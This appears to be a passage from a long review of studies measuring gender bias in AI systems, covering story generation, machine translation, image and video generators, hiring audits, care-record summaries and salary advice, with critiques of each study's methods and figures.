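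For GPT-4o, tau was 0.57 with the ratings and 0.54 with the labour statistics, which means that about 78% and 77% of job pairs were in the same order. The gap between the two values was wider for other models, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.46 and 0.34). But the official categories are often broader than the rated ones, which could lower the agreement with the statistics. For example, "writer" and "author" have separate ratings but share one labour figure. The ratings are also from 2003. The results show clearly that the models keep a conventional ranking of jobs, but not that they prefer outdated stereotypes to current facts.

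### Animals without a gender

*Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026), a University of Washington study, examined gender bias in stories about talking animals. The researchers chose animals because developers may have trained their models to vary the gender of doctors and engineers, but probably not of animals. Six models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, completed an English story in which one of seven animals announces "I must go to the river", or to a farm, kitchen or store. The researchers collected 23,800 stories of up to three sentences.

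Only 2% of the animals were female, while 41% were male. The other 57% had no gender, because the model called the animal "it" or "they" or just repeated its name. More than half of the female animals were in stories about cats. GPT-5.1 made 65% of its animals male, the highest share of any model, including the older GPT-4o. Changing the model's temperature or the story's setting had little effect.

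In an earlier survey, 1,327 people completed almost the same story and made 13% of the animals female and 40% male. The models made practically the same share male. They wrote more neutral stories than people did, and almost all of that difference came from having fewer female characters. Among animals with a male or female pronoun, 25% were female in people's stories and 5% in the models'.

Finkley and colleagues argue that models trained to avoid assumptions about gender can erase women. Neutral wording did not help non-binary characters either. According to the University of Washington (2026), the models used "they" for a single animal only twice, while people did so in about 3% of their responses.

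The human figures come from readers of *The Pudding*, an online publication, and may not be typical. The study also cannot show that training for neutrality caused the pattern, because it did not compare versions of a model with and without such training. But it shows a weakness in tests that drop or average out ambiguous characters. A score based on the 57% would make the models look restrained, and only the remaining 43% show how rarely they make an animal female.

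### What the characters talk about

Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues found in *More of the Same* that models can include more women and still describe women and men differently. Counting characters by gender therefore does not measure how a model portrays them. Researchers can test for differences in portrayal by specifying the characters' gender in the prompt and comparing what the model writes about them.

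For *Gender Bias in Large Language Models across Multiple Languages*, GPT-4 wrote two-line dialogues in six languages, each between two women, two men, or a woman and a man. Student volunteers sorted the dialogues by topic. The table gives the share of dialogues on three of the topics.

| Language | Appearance, two women | Career, two women | Career, two men | Complaints, woman to man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
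| English | 8% | 42% | 56% | 38% |
| French | 8% | 22% | 32% | 14% |
| Spanish | 6% | 24% | 36% | 32% |
| Chinese | 46% | 22% | 58% | 50% |
| Japanese | 52% | 22% | 48% | 6% |
| Korean | 40% | 12% | 16% | 4% |

In every language, two men talked about careers more often than two women did, but the stereotype that women talk about appearance was largely regional. Appearance took up 40% to 52% of the conversations between women in the East Asian languages and no more than 8% in the European ones. Two men hardly ever discussed appearance in any language.

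According to the paper, GPT-4 wrote 100 dialogues for each pair of speakers, but every percentage in its tables is even, which suggests there were 50. The difference in appearance would be far too large to be chance with either number, but it may have a simple cause. A two-line dialogue has room for little more than an opening remark, and a compliment on someone's clothes may be a more common opening in the East Asian training text. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

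Debates can show another kind of bias. In *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes*, Saeed, Abdul-Mageed and Shehata (2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, DeepSeek and Llama 3 a total of 8,400 debate prompts in seven languages, a quarter of them about women's rights. The model had to choose one group as "modern" and another as "stereotyped" from a list of Western, Arab, South Asian, Indian and African people, then write a debate in which the modern group defended reform and the other opposed it.

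These prompts measure which region a model portrays as hostile to women's rights, not how it portrays women compared with men. They also leave little room for a neutral answer, because the model has to put some group in the stereotyped role in every debate. Saeed and colleagues found that the models consistently presented Western groups as modern across all four subjects (women's rights, religion, terrorism and economic development). The biases were stronger in languages with less training text, such as Swahili and Nigerian Pidgin.

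*StereoTales* used prompts that specified one characteristic of the main character, such as a low income or a job in office support, and a situation, such as a job interview, and left everything else to the model. Le Jeune and colleagues searched about 650,000 stories in ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Ukrainian, for characteristics that appeared together unusually often. All 23 models linked non-binary people with the arts and creative industries. The link between office support jobs and women appeared in all ten languages, though not in every model. The people who judged which associations were harmful all lived in the United Kingdom, so they may have missed stereotypes that are offensive elsewhere.

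The method can also miss stereotypes about women in models that write many of them. To count, an association had to have a "lift" of at least 2, where

lift = share of women among office support workers ÷ share of women among all main characters

If women are 35% of all characters and 84% of office support workers, the lift is 84 ÷ 35, or 2.4, and the test flags the association. In GPT-5.4's stories, 60% of the characters are women, so the lift cannot exceed 100 ÷ 60, or 1.67. The test would not flag the link from office support to women even if every office support worker in those stories were a woman.

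## Translation and image generation when the prompt leaves gender open

Translation systems and image generators often have to add a gender that the prompt leaves open, whereas language models writing stories can leave it out, as they did with most of the talking animals. A Turkish sentence about a doctor need not reveal whether the doctor is a woman or a man, but its English translation usually starts with "he" or "she". A request for a photo of a doctor's face can leave gender open too, but the face will normally look like a man's or a woman's. In both tasks, researchers can count how often the system adds each gender.

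### One Turkish pronoun, two occupations

Turkish uses the pronoun *o* for "he", "she" and "it", so the same simple sentence can have several English translations. *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2018) describes which ones Google's system used to choose.

| Turkish | Possible translations | Google Translate's earlier choice |
|---|---|---|
| O bir doktor | He is / she is / they are a doctor | He is a doctor |
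| O bir hemşire | He is / she is / they are a nurse | She is a nurse |

"He" for the doctor and "she" for the nurse could each be correct. But the sentences differ only in the occupation, so the difference in pronouns must come from what the system associates with each job.

The problem also arises in the other direction. To translate "I spoke to the doctor" into Spanish, a system normally has to choose between *el médico* and *la médica*. A masculine translation is weaker evidence of bias here, because it may only follow the convention of using the masculine when gender is unspecified. But that convention does not explain why a system would write *el médico* for the doctor and *la enfermera* for the nurse, since following it consistently would make both masculine.

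### Early tests and Google's paired translations

In April 2018, Prates, Avelar and Lamb tested Google Translate with sentences that named a job but not a gender (*Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, 2018). The sentences covered 12 languages, including Hungarian, Yoruba and Swahili, and 1,019 job titles from US labour statistics. The researchers compared how often "he" appeared with the share of men in each job, rather than with an equal split between "he" and "she". Google Translate used "he" much more often than the share of men would predict, especially for jobs in science and technology.

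The overall result depends on the list of jobs. The US statistics divide factory work so finely that 264 of the titles, about a quarter, are production jobs. American figures are also a doubtful guide to what a Yoruba speaker means. The paper wrongly treats the Hungarian *ápolónő* (nurse), which Google translated with "she", as a neutral word, though the ending *nő* means "woman".

*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, by Stanovsky and colleagues (2019), introduced WinoMT, a test for translation from English into languages with grammatical gender. A typical sentence is "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books." The pronoun refers to the librarian, so an Italian translation should use *la bibliotecaria*, not *il bibliotecario*. Software finds the word for "librarian" in the translation and checks whether its gender matches the pronoun's. The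 test has 3,888 sentences, some of which fit stereotypes while others contradict them.

These sentences state the gender, unlike the Turkish ones, so a mismatch is clearly an error. Stanovsky and colleagues found gender-biased errors in all their experiments. They warned that the sentences are artificial and that developers could easily tune a system to the test without improving its other translations.

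In December 2018, Google began showing a feminine and a masculine translation side by side. Someone who entered the Turkish sentence *o bir doktor* saw both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor". From English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, the feature covered only single words, such as "surgeon". In 2020, Google added sentence translations from Persian, Finnish and Hungarian, according to the newsletter *Dynamically Typed*.

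Paired translations, which give a feminine and a masculine version, leave the choice to the user, who may know the person's gender. They don't include a non-binary option. They are also harder to offer for longer texts, because a paragraph about three people of unknown gender has eight possible combinations of feminine and masculine forms.

The change also applied only to Google's product. *Examining Covert Gender Bias* (2021) tested four systems on Turkish sentences and lists 17 occupations for which at least three of the systems used female pronouns. Six are types of nurse, and most of the rest are in beauty, fashion and other health work.

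### ChatGPT on Bengali and five other languages

In *ChatGPT Perpetuates Gender Bias in Machine Translation and Ignores Non-Gendered Pronouns*, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) repeated the pronoun test on ChatGPT soon after its release. They used 50 common US occupations and six languages with genderless pronouns.

| Translated from | "He" | "She" | "He/she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 29 | 11 | 6 |
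| Farsi | 39 | 8 | 3 |
| Malay | 38 | 10 | 2 |
| Tagalog | 39 | 9 | 2 |
| Thai | 35 | 13 | 2 |
| Turkish | 39 | 8 | 3 |

ChatGPT never used "they". The researchers repeated the Bengali test on ten days, and the pronoun changed between days for the four occupations missing from the Bengali row, including chef. They tested the other languages only once, so some of the differences between rows may be chance. ChatGPT used "he" for doctors and "she" for nurses in all six languages. The similarity between largely unrelated languages suggests that ChatGPT relied on its associations with English job titles more than on local norms, though the test can't separate the two.

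A person's other activities could override their job in determining which pronoun ChatGPT chose. Ghosh and Caliskan wrote Bengali sentences about someone who gets up, does an activity and goes to work as, for example, a doctor. If the person cooked, cleaned or read a book, ChatGPT translated the pronoun as "she" for all eight occupations tested, including doctor and engineer.

When translating from English into Bengali, ChatGPT rendered the singular "they" in "They are a doctor" as a plural Bengali pronoun, which made the sentence ungrammatical. This happened for every occupation on every day tested. For "he", ChatGPT used the respectful pronoun *tini*, but for women in the same jobs it used a more familiar one. Counting masculine and feminine forms would not show this difference, because both Bengali pronouns are genderless.

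### Translation systems tested in 2025 and 2026

*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) tested 15 systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google Translate, on 1,827 sentences in Basque, which has neither gendered pronouns nor grammatical gender. All the systems translated the sentences into Spanish, and all but one also translated them into French. The paper compared the results with July 2025 figures from the Basque public employment service, a much closer reference than US statistics.

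Every system favoured masculine forms. In Spanish, the correlation between the gender balance of the translations and that of the Basque workforce was highest for GPT-5 (0.49), with Meta's open translation model NLLB-200 second (0.44). It was 0.39 for Google Translate and 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4. Adapting Llama 3.1 70B to Basque raised its correlation from 0.22 to 0.41. The translations therefore partly reflected which jobs women do, but the systems used the masculine for most of those jobs too.

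To measure the excess for each job, Murillo and colleagues used this score:

(share of masculine translations ÷ share of men in the job) − 1

Housekeeper had the highest score, 23.4 in Spanish. Men hold 3.5% of housekeeping jobs, so the score implies that about 85% of the translations were masculine. Tailor scored only 12.4, although about 98% of its translations were masculine, because men make up a larger share of tailors, 7.3%. The score thus depends heavily on how few men hold the job. The published figures for cashiers imply that 104% of the translations were masculine, so at least one figure must be wrong.

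The masculine generic could account for much of this result. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) therefore measured two things in English-to-Italian translations in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*. First, they replaced "he" and "she" in the WinoMT sentences with "they" to find out which gender a model chooses when the sentence gives no clue. Then they compared pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they use "he" or "she", and counted a pair as correct only if the model got both right. A model that makes every librarian feminine would get half of the individual sentences right but none of the pairs.

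The study tested three related 7-billion-parameter models: Llama 2; TowerBase, which is Llama 2 with further training on translation data; and TowerInstruct, which is TowerBase with post-training on translation instructions.

| | Masculine without a clue | Both sentences correct | Correct when the English had "she" | Correct when the English had "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 85% | 13% | 23% | 81% |
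| TowerBase | 86% | 12% | 23% | 78% |
| TowerInstruct | 75% | 37% | 52% | 73% |

The first column doesn't prove bias, since an Italian writer who followed the convention would score 100%. The results in the other columns are harder to excuse because the English stated the gender. Llama 2 and TowerBase never translated "mechanic" with the feminine *la meccanica*, even when the English used "she". Post-training made the model more accurate for women but somewhat less accurate for men. The software could not identify a gender in 9% to 13% of the translations and counted them as errors, so the true accuracy may be a little higher.

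These models are small and old, but the researchers also report that in September 2025 ChatGPT translated a farmer whom the English called "she" as the masculine *il contadino*, and a male housekeeper as the feminine *la governante*. The second error may be partly due to vocabulary, since *il governante* usually means a ruler. These two examples show that such errors still occurred, but not how common they were. *ConGA* (2026) found a strong preference for the masculine in both language models it tested when the English gave no clue to gender.

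### The extra work of a feminine translation

*What the Harm?*, a 2024 study by Savoldi and colleagues, measured how this preference affects users. Eighty-eight people, professional translators and high-school students, corrected Google Translate's output from English into Italian, Spanish or German. Each set had 250 sentences referring to people. Every sentence had two versions, one with feminine and one with masculine forms, and different participants corrected each version.

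On average, editing a set took 2 hours 27 minutes for feminine forms and 1 hour 8 minutes for masculine ones. Participants had to change 221 of the 250 sentences to make them feminine but only 64 to make them masculine. According to the paper's summary, feminine forms required four times as much editing, but the averages in its results come to 3.2 times as much.

The gap was smallest for Italian sentences in which the English stated the gender, where feminine versions took 36% longer. For sentences that left it open, feminine versions took 81% longer in Spanish, 178% longer in Italian and 334% longer in German. Much of the gap results from the masculine default, because a sentence that is already masculine needs no change. But a woman translating her own biography has to make the changes whether the default comes from a stereotype or from grammar. Google's paired translations would not have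 helped much, because the 2018 version covered only single words when translating from English into these languages.

The researchers also calculated that, under one common pricing scheme, correcting the Italian translation of 5,629 words would cost €202.63 for feminine forms and €177.30 for masculine ones. The scheme charges a higher rate once a measure of editing passes 10, and the feminine versions scored 10.9. At 9.9 the prices would have been equal, so the 14% surcharge is less robust than the difference in time. If the translator is paid per word instead, the client pays the same for both versions and the translator does the additional work without extra pay.

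Every sentence in the study mentioned a person whose gender had to be specified, so the gap would be smaller in a text about engine parts, for example. Standard automatic measures of bias correlated only weakly with the extra editing (−0.19), so a system could score better on them without saving women much time.

### Image prompts in nine languages

Image generators let researchers study the same kind of choice in languages that never have to mark gender in text. *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for this purpose called MAGBIG, which covers 150 occupations, such as accountant, firefighter, maid and CEO, and 20 adjectives, such as "ambitious" and "emotional". The researchers wrote the prompts in English and machine-translated them into Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean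 and Spanish. A native speaker of each language then checked every prompt and corrected about one in ten.

The occupations appear in four types of prompt, all of which ask for a photo of the person's face. In German, the prompts for an insurance agent look like this:

| Type | Description of the person | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | eines Versicherungsagenten (masculine form) | All nine |
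| Indirect | einer Person, die Versicherung als Beruf verkauft ("a person who sells insurance as a profession") | All nine |
| Feminine | einer Versicherungsagentin | Arabic, French, German, Italian, Spanish |
| Gender star | eine\*r Versicherungsagent\*in | German |

The direct prompts use the masculine as the generic form in the five languages with gendered job titles. The gender star is a German spelling that joins the masculine and feminine forms and is meant to include people of any gender.

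Five models (MultiFusion, AltDiffusion, MuLan, CogView4 and Lumina 2) generated 100 pictures with a visible face for each prompt, more than 1.8 million in total. A program called FairFace labelled each face as male or female. The researchers then calculated how far the share of women was from half for each prompt and averaged the results:

bias = average of |share of women − 0.5|

This is half of the index that Kalhor and Bahrak used for names, and it likewise can't show which gender a model favours. In a separate count for MultiFusion and AltDiffusion, more occupations had a male majority than a female one.

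As in Sun's test, even random choices would score above zero, so the researchers compared the models' scores with a random baseline. They simulated it with twice the spread of 100 coin tosses, which gives a baseline of about 0.08 instead of 0.04. This made the test stricter than necessary, but all five models still showed clear bias.

### Why Spanish and French gave different results

The same model and random starting point produced almost identical pictures for English "doctor" and German *Doktor*, except that the person's apparent gender changed. In a small sample from AltDiffusion, German prompts for an ambitious person produced only images of women, while Japanese prompts produced only images of men.

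Grammatical gender does not explain the pattern. MultiFusion was much more biased in Spanish than in French, although both languages have masculine and feminine job titles. Direct prompts in English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese also produced strong bias without a masculine form to trigger it. In a university press release by Rinner (2025), one of the researchers says that language structures considerably influence the bias. The experiment shows that the prompt language matters, but the same release reports no clear link to grammar. A plausible cause is that the training images or captions differ between languages, but the researchers did not test this.

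A model can get a low bias score without being fair. MultiFusion's developers did not train it on Arabic or Japanese, and its scores in those languages were close to the random baseline. Its pictures often had little to do with the occupation in the prompt, so the model apparently did not understand the prompts well enough to apply a stereotype.

### What neutral wording changed

Indirect prompts reduced bias on average, but it stayed far above the baseline. Bias fell most for AltDiffusion and for French prompts. For MultiFusion in English and Spanish, and for AltDiffusion in Chinese, the change was small enough to be due to chance. Explicitly feminine prompts produced almost only images of women, so the models could draw a female firefighter but rarely did unless the prompt specified a woman.

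The gender star lowered the bias in German slightly more than indirect wording did. This may be due more to its spelling than to its neutrality. A model splits *Jurist\*in* ("lawyer") into *Jurist*, the star and the feminine ending *in*, as in *Juristin*, a female lawyer. The star itself is rare in training text and seems to have little effect. Using the gender-star form could change a male lawyer into a female one, but it did not usually change women into men in jobs that the model already drew as female.

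Neutral, indirect prompts also produced pictures that matched the job title less well, according to a program that compares images with text. The pictures often showed someone at work against a detailed background instead of a portrait, and the models needed between 5% and 12% more attempts to produce 100 visible faces. This does not necessarily make the pictures worse, since a prompt that describes an activity calls for a scene. But if a model recognises the job less reliably from a description, it may also apply the stereotype less often, which could explain some of the improvement.

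### Newer image and video generators

*Newer Is Not Fairer* compared four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models. Across 20 occupations, men made up 77% of the people drawn by versions 1.5 and 2.1, 81% in SDXL and 70% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew 55% of social workers as women, up from 20–29% in the earlier versions but below the 82% in the US workforce. It drew 98% of pilots as men, a higher share than in the earlier versions.

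The same paper compared these models with OpenAI's GPT-image-1 on five occupations, and OpenAI's model drew 68.5% men while the open models drew 84.5%. The comparison favours OpenAI because the researchers chose the five occupations on which the open models were most stereotyped, where any other model would probably look better. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) used 30 professions and found that none of its models, which included OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Meta's Emu, was clearly closer than the others to drawing equal numbers of men and women.

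Attempts to correct such defaults can go too far. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people after users shared pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War and of women as popes. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The episode mainly concerned race and history, but most of the language models that Kazemi and colleagues asked for balanced characters similarly overshot.

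More recent Google and OpenAI models have opposite gender defaults. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), Balestrio generated 400 images per model in January 2026 for each of four prompts that mention no job. The table gives the share of women.

| Prompt | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| "an individual" | 89.8% | 8.0% |
| "a person" | 99.0% | 36.2% |
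| "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% |
| All four | 93.7% | 29.4% |

Averaged over both models, 61.5% of the people were women, a mild imbalance that is not representative of either model. For OpenAI's model, changing "a human being" to "someone" had a larger effect than most differences between languages or model versions in other studies. Balestrio treated both systems as black boxes, so the cause is unknown. Attributing Gemini's many women to the kind of tuning that went wrong in 2024 would be a guess. The software also classified over 96% of the people as white.

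There is less evidence on video. *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models* (2025) found that OpenAI's Sora showed secretaries only as women. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) generated 30 videos for each occupation and compared them with 2024 workforce figures. Thirty videos are enough to detect an extreme skew, but if half showed women, the true share could be anywhere from about 32% to 68%.

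### How face software and job lists affect the results

Most of these image studies depend on programs that classify faces as male or female by appearance. These programs have no category for non-binary people, and they make mistakes. The labels from one such program, FairFace, matched those of human raters on 93.2% of 250 test images, but those images came from Stable Diffusion 1.5, not from the five models in MAGBIG.

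Gender-labelling mistakes that affect women and men equally make a skew look smaller. If 97% of the engineers in a model's images are men and the labelling program mislabels 7% of each gender, it will report about 90% men. Mistakes in one direction are more serious because they can create a false majority. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, 58% of the people in ten traditionally female jobs appeared to be men. If the labelling program, DeepFace, had labelled a fifth of the women as men and made no other mistakes, the true figure would be 47%, a minority.

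There is no evidence that DeepFace was that inaccurate. One of the researchers checked 50 pictures and agreed with the program on 48, but that sample is too small to rule out that DeepFace misjudged one gender more often than the other. The researchers also chose a setting that makes DeepFace assign a gender even when it finds no face, which could matter for pictures of a construction worker in a helmet or a firefighter in a mask. The finding that 76% of all the people were men is more reliable, because only a very large error could produce that figure if the true split were even.

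The choice of occupations also affects the size of the gap. Women make up an average of 50% of workers across the 20 occupations in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, so using equal shares or US workforce statistics as the baseline gives almost the same overall result, though the results differ within the list. Measured against the workforce statistics, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew 41 percentage points too few women in traditionally female jobs, but only 13 too few in traditionally male ones. Where women hold 4% of jobs, as in construction, a model can't fall more than 4 points short. A list with more such jobs would produce a higher share of men but a smaller gap from the workforce.

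MAGBIG compares every job with an even split between men and women. A model that drew 96% of construction workers as men would match US statistics but still score 0.46 out of 0.5. Friedrich and colleagues chose equal shares because no single country's workforce can be the reference for models used around the world. Their scores therefore measure how strongly a model links jobs to one gender, but not whether it exaggerates the gender division of work in a given country.

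## Audits of hiring, pay advice and care records

Bias scores for images and translations depend on which population researchers compare them with. Paired audits don't need a comparison population. They use two versions of a CV, care record or question that differ only in gender, so any consistent gap between the answers must come from that difference. Paired audits come closer than any other test to measuring unequal treatment. Economists used the method before language models existed, sending employers identical CVs under different names and counting the replies.

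### A worked example

Suppose a screening system reads 1,000 CVs, once with a man's name and once with a woman's.

| | Woman called back | Woman rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man called back | 220 | 80 | 300 |
| Man rejected | 20 | 680 | 700 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

The callback rate is 30% for men and 24% for women. The system made the same decision for both applicants in 900 pairs. In the other 100, it called back only the man 80 times and only the woman 20 times. If gender made no difference, these 100 pairs would split roughly evenly. A language model can give different answers to identical text, so some of these pairs might have differed anyway, but that randomness should not favour either gender.

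An audit's result also depends on what the researchers change. A name can suggest race, age or class as well as gender. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) adds a title, pronouns and descriptive phrases to the name. The white male version of one sales CV belongs to "Mr. Daniel Hill (he/him)" and describes him as strong and experienced. If the descriptions differ between versions, the audit measures the combined effect of the name and the wording.

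*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) included CVs without names as a control, to show whether a gender gap came from a bonus for one gender or a penalty for the other. One DeepSeek model rated a human-resources CV higher with a female name than with no name, while a male name neither raised nor lowered the rating.

### Job advertisements from India

In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) tested six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 332,044 English-language job advertisements from an Indian government portal. For each advertisement, the models chose whether to interview Mr. X or Ms. X, who were equally qualified. Their female callback rate is the share of choices that went to Ms. X. Parity is 50% because a model could choose only one candidate, unlike in the worked example, where the system could call back both applicants.

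| Model | Ms. X chosen | Ms. X chosen, names in reverse order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 1.4% | 99.9% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 | 17.3% | 19.6% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 | 41.0% | 41.1% | 41% |
| Granite 3.1 | 61.3% | 79.6% | 70% |
| Llama 3 | 73.2% | 99.5% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 | 87.3% | 99.2% | 93% |

Ministral mostly chose by position, which is why it looks like the most sexist model in the first column. In the original order, three models favoured men and three favoured women, so the callback rates don't support Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's conclusion that most of the models tend to favour men. Averaged over both orders, only Qwen and Llama 3.1 clearly favoured men.

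An equal number of callbacks would not mean that women and men were recommended for the same jobs. To measure this, the researchers used the index of dissimilarity, which adds up the differences between the two distributions across occupations and halves the total. If a model recommends women for 60 care jobs and 40 construction jobs, and men for 30 and 70, the index is

½ × (|0.60 − 0.30| + |0.40 − 0.70|) = 0.30

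An occupational segregation index of 0.30 means that 30% of the women would have to change occupation for their distribution across jobs to match the men's. After the researchers adjusted each model to choose women half the time, the index ranged from 0.21 for Granite and Qwen to 0.38 for Gemma. Most models also recommended women for lower-paid jobs than men. The pay gap was about 9% for Llama 3.1 and 57% for Ministral, while Llama 3 recommended women for jobs that paid about 16% more. However, only 36% of the advertisements gave a salary.

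Llama 3.1 was also more likely to recommend women when a job advertisement mentioned flexible hours or a need for empathy, and men when it mentioned night shifts, frequent travel or advanced coding.

### Audits that favoured women

*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026; preprint 2025) tested 22 models by giving each a job description and two full CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. Each model chose a candidate, then chose again with the names swapped. Across 70 occupations, the models picked the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model favoured women by a statistically significant margin.

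A model that always chose the better CV, or always chose the first candidate, would pick one man and one woman per pair of CVs. The excess of women therefore means that in at least 14% of pairs, a model picked whichever CV had the woman's name. Rozado describes the effect as small to medium, based on a Cohen's h of 0.28, which measures the distance between the women's share of 56.9% and the men's share of 43.1%. But those shares always add up to 100%, so comparing them counts the same skew twice. Measured against the expected 50%, h is 0.14, which is small.

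*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also found that models including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o favoured women when scoring CVs with randomly assigned qualifications and names. The scores depended on the combination of gender and race, and VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes the pattern as markedly different from the usual biases of human recruiters.

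Knowledge at Wharton's *How to detect bias in large language models* describes an audit in which 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rated job applicants to a US school district. The models rated women and racial minorities slightly higher than white men, often by only a few percentage points. Changing the instructions or removing the interview transcripts made little difference. The researchers suspect that post-training intended to correct bias caused the preference, but they did not test this.

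### Audits that favoured men

A University of Washington simulation, which its researchers summarise in Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, found the opposite. HR Dive reports that the tools favoured female-associated names only 11% of the time, which almost certainly means in 11% of the study's 27 tests (three), not that women made up 11% of the selected candidates. *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (Dunham, 2026) reports equal selection rates for women and men in 37% of the tests (ten), so men's names did better in the remaining 14.

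An earlier case is Amazon's experimental CV-screening tool, which the company abandoned after internal audits found gender bias, as Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi recount.

### Why the hiring audits disagree

| Audit | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | Choose Mr. X or Ms. X for an Indian job | 18% to 93% women, depending on the model |
| Rozado, pairs | Choose between two full CVs | 57% women |
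| Rozado, single CVs | Rate one CV from 1 to 10 | Negligible difference |
| University of Washington | Rank real CVs for a job | Men ahead in 14 of 27 tests, women in 3 |

The models Rozado tested showed a preference for women when they compared two CVs, but almost none when they rated the same CVs one at a time. These results are compatible, because ratings from 1 to 10 leave room for ties, while a forced choice can turn a very slight preference into a decision. An employer that asks a model for scores could therefore see much less bias than one that asks it to pick a winner.

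The audits also differed in how much information they gave about the candidates. *JobFair* (2024) distinguishes statistical bias, which shrinks as the model gets more information about an applicant, from taste-based bias, which does not. Mr. X and Ms. X had no work history and differed only in title, so a model had little basis for choosing between them except its associations between gender and the job. Full CVs give it other reasons to choose. But missing information cannot be the whole explanation, because changing the content of the CVs had little effect on the bias that *JobFair* measured. Seven of the ten models in that study were biased against men in at least one industry.

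The results also differ partly because the studies used different kinds of models. Gemma 2 9B favoured women in both Rozado's study and the Indian study. The Washington simulation used embedding models, which compare the text of a CV with that of a job description instead of answering a question. These models may not have had the post-training that could make a chatbot favour women.

Differences between models can't fully explain why audits disagree. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two CV audits of the same version of ChatGPT 3.5. One found extensive gender and racial bias, while the other found neither but did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation.

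The effect of country on gender bias is unknown. The Indian study differed from Rozado's in its jobs, its task and most of its models, so its results do not show that models treat Indian women differently. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which examines hiring in a Japanese context, suggests that the direction of bias may depend on how researchers frame the task and on gendered language in the job description. To isolate the effect of country, researchers would need to give the same models equivalent CVs and advertisements from several countries.

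### Summaries of care records in London

Health and care services in the United States and the United Kingdom use language models to summarise long case notes. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested whether the summaries change with the person's gender. The study used social workers' descriptions of older people's needs, which a London council recorded between 2010 and 2020. It left out notes that would not describe a comparable situation if the gender were reversed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy or domestic violence.

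Llama 3 first corrected spelling and punctuation, then wrote a gender-swapped copy of each note. For example, "Mrs Jones is an older lady" became "Mr Jones is an older gentleman". Rickman discarded pairs whose versions differed in number of sentences or words per sentence, which left 617. Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

Llama 3's summaries showed no significant gender differences in sentiment, themes or individual words. Google's Gemma, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, showed the largest differences, larger than those of two models from 2019. The table shows how many times Gemma used certain words.

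| Word or theme | Summaries about women | Summaries about men |
|---|---|---|
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |

The word "text" was common because Gemma often began a woman's summary with "The text describes" and a man's by describing him directly. In one pair of summaries, the man went to hospital with delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman had "health complications". In another, the man had a "complex medical history", while the woman was "living alone in a town house". Rickman found only 18 invented diagnoses across all the models' summaries, so the differences came mainly from what Gemma left out.

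These pairs are more extreme than average. Overall, Gemma used only 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men. The p-values for these totals are probably too small, because the significance tests treat every word as independent even though each model summarised the same note six times. The differences for words such as "text" are large enough that this doesn't matter, and a separate analysis comparing summaries of the same note confirmed them.

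Gemma's summaries of men were also more negative in tone. In a care record, a negative description can help someone get support, because councils allocate care according to need, though the same tone in a story might count as bias against men. Rickman therefore argues that Gemma's milder descriptions of women could lead to less care for them. The study did not observe care decisions, and a social worker who meets the person may notice what the summary omits.

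Llama 3's good result may not apply to other tasks either. Rickman cites research that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised material from Wikipedia.

### Advice on what salary to ask for

AI advice can also affect pay. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) tested what opening salary five models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, would recommend requesting for jobs in Denver, Colorado. The prompts stated the job's field and seniority and, in some versions, who the applicant was. Each model answered every combination 30 times. The Next Web's *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (2025) reports that the models consistently advised women to ask for less than equally qualified men.

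A much larger study, *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026), followed in October 2026. The researchers first sent 6,000 open-ended requests from invented marketing managers, IT managers and management consultants who stated their gender. Recommendations for men were $2,408 higher on average. They then sent 80,000 requests to four models, indicating gender only through names and pronouns. All four models recommended higher salaries for men, by $5,820 on average.

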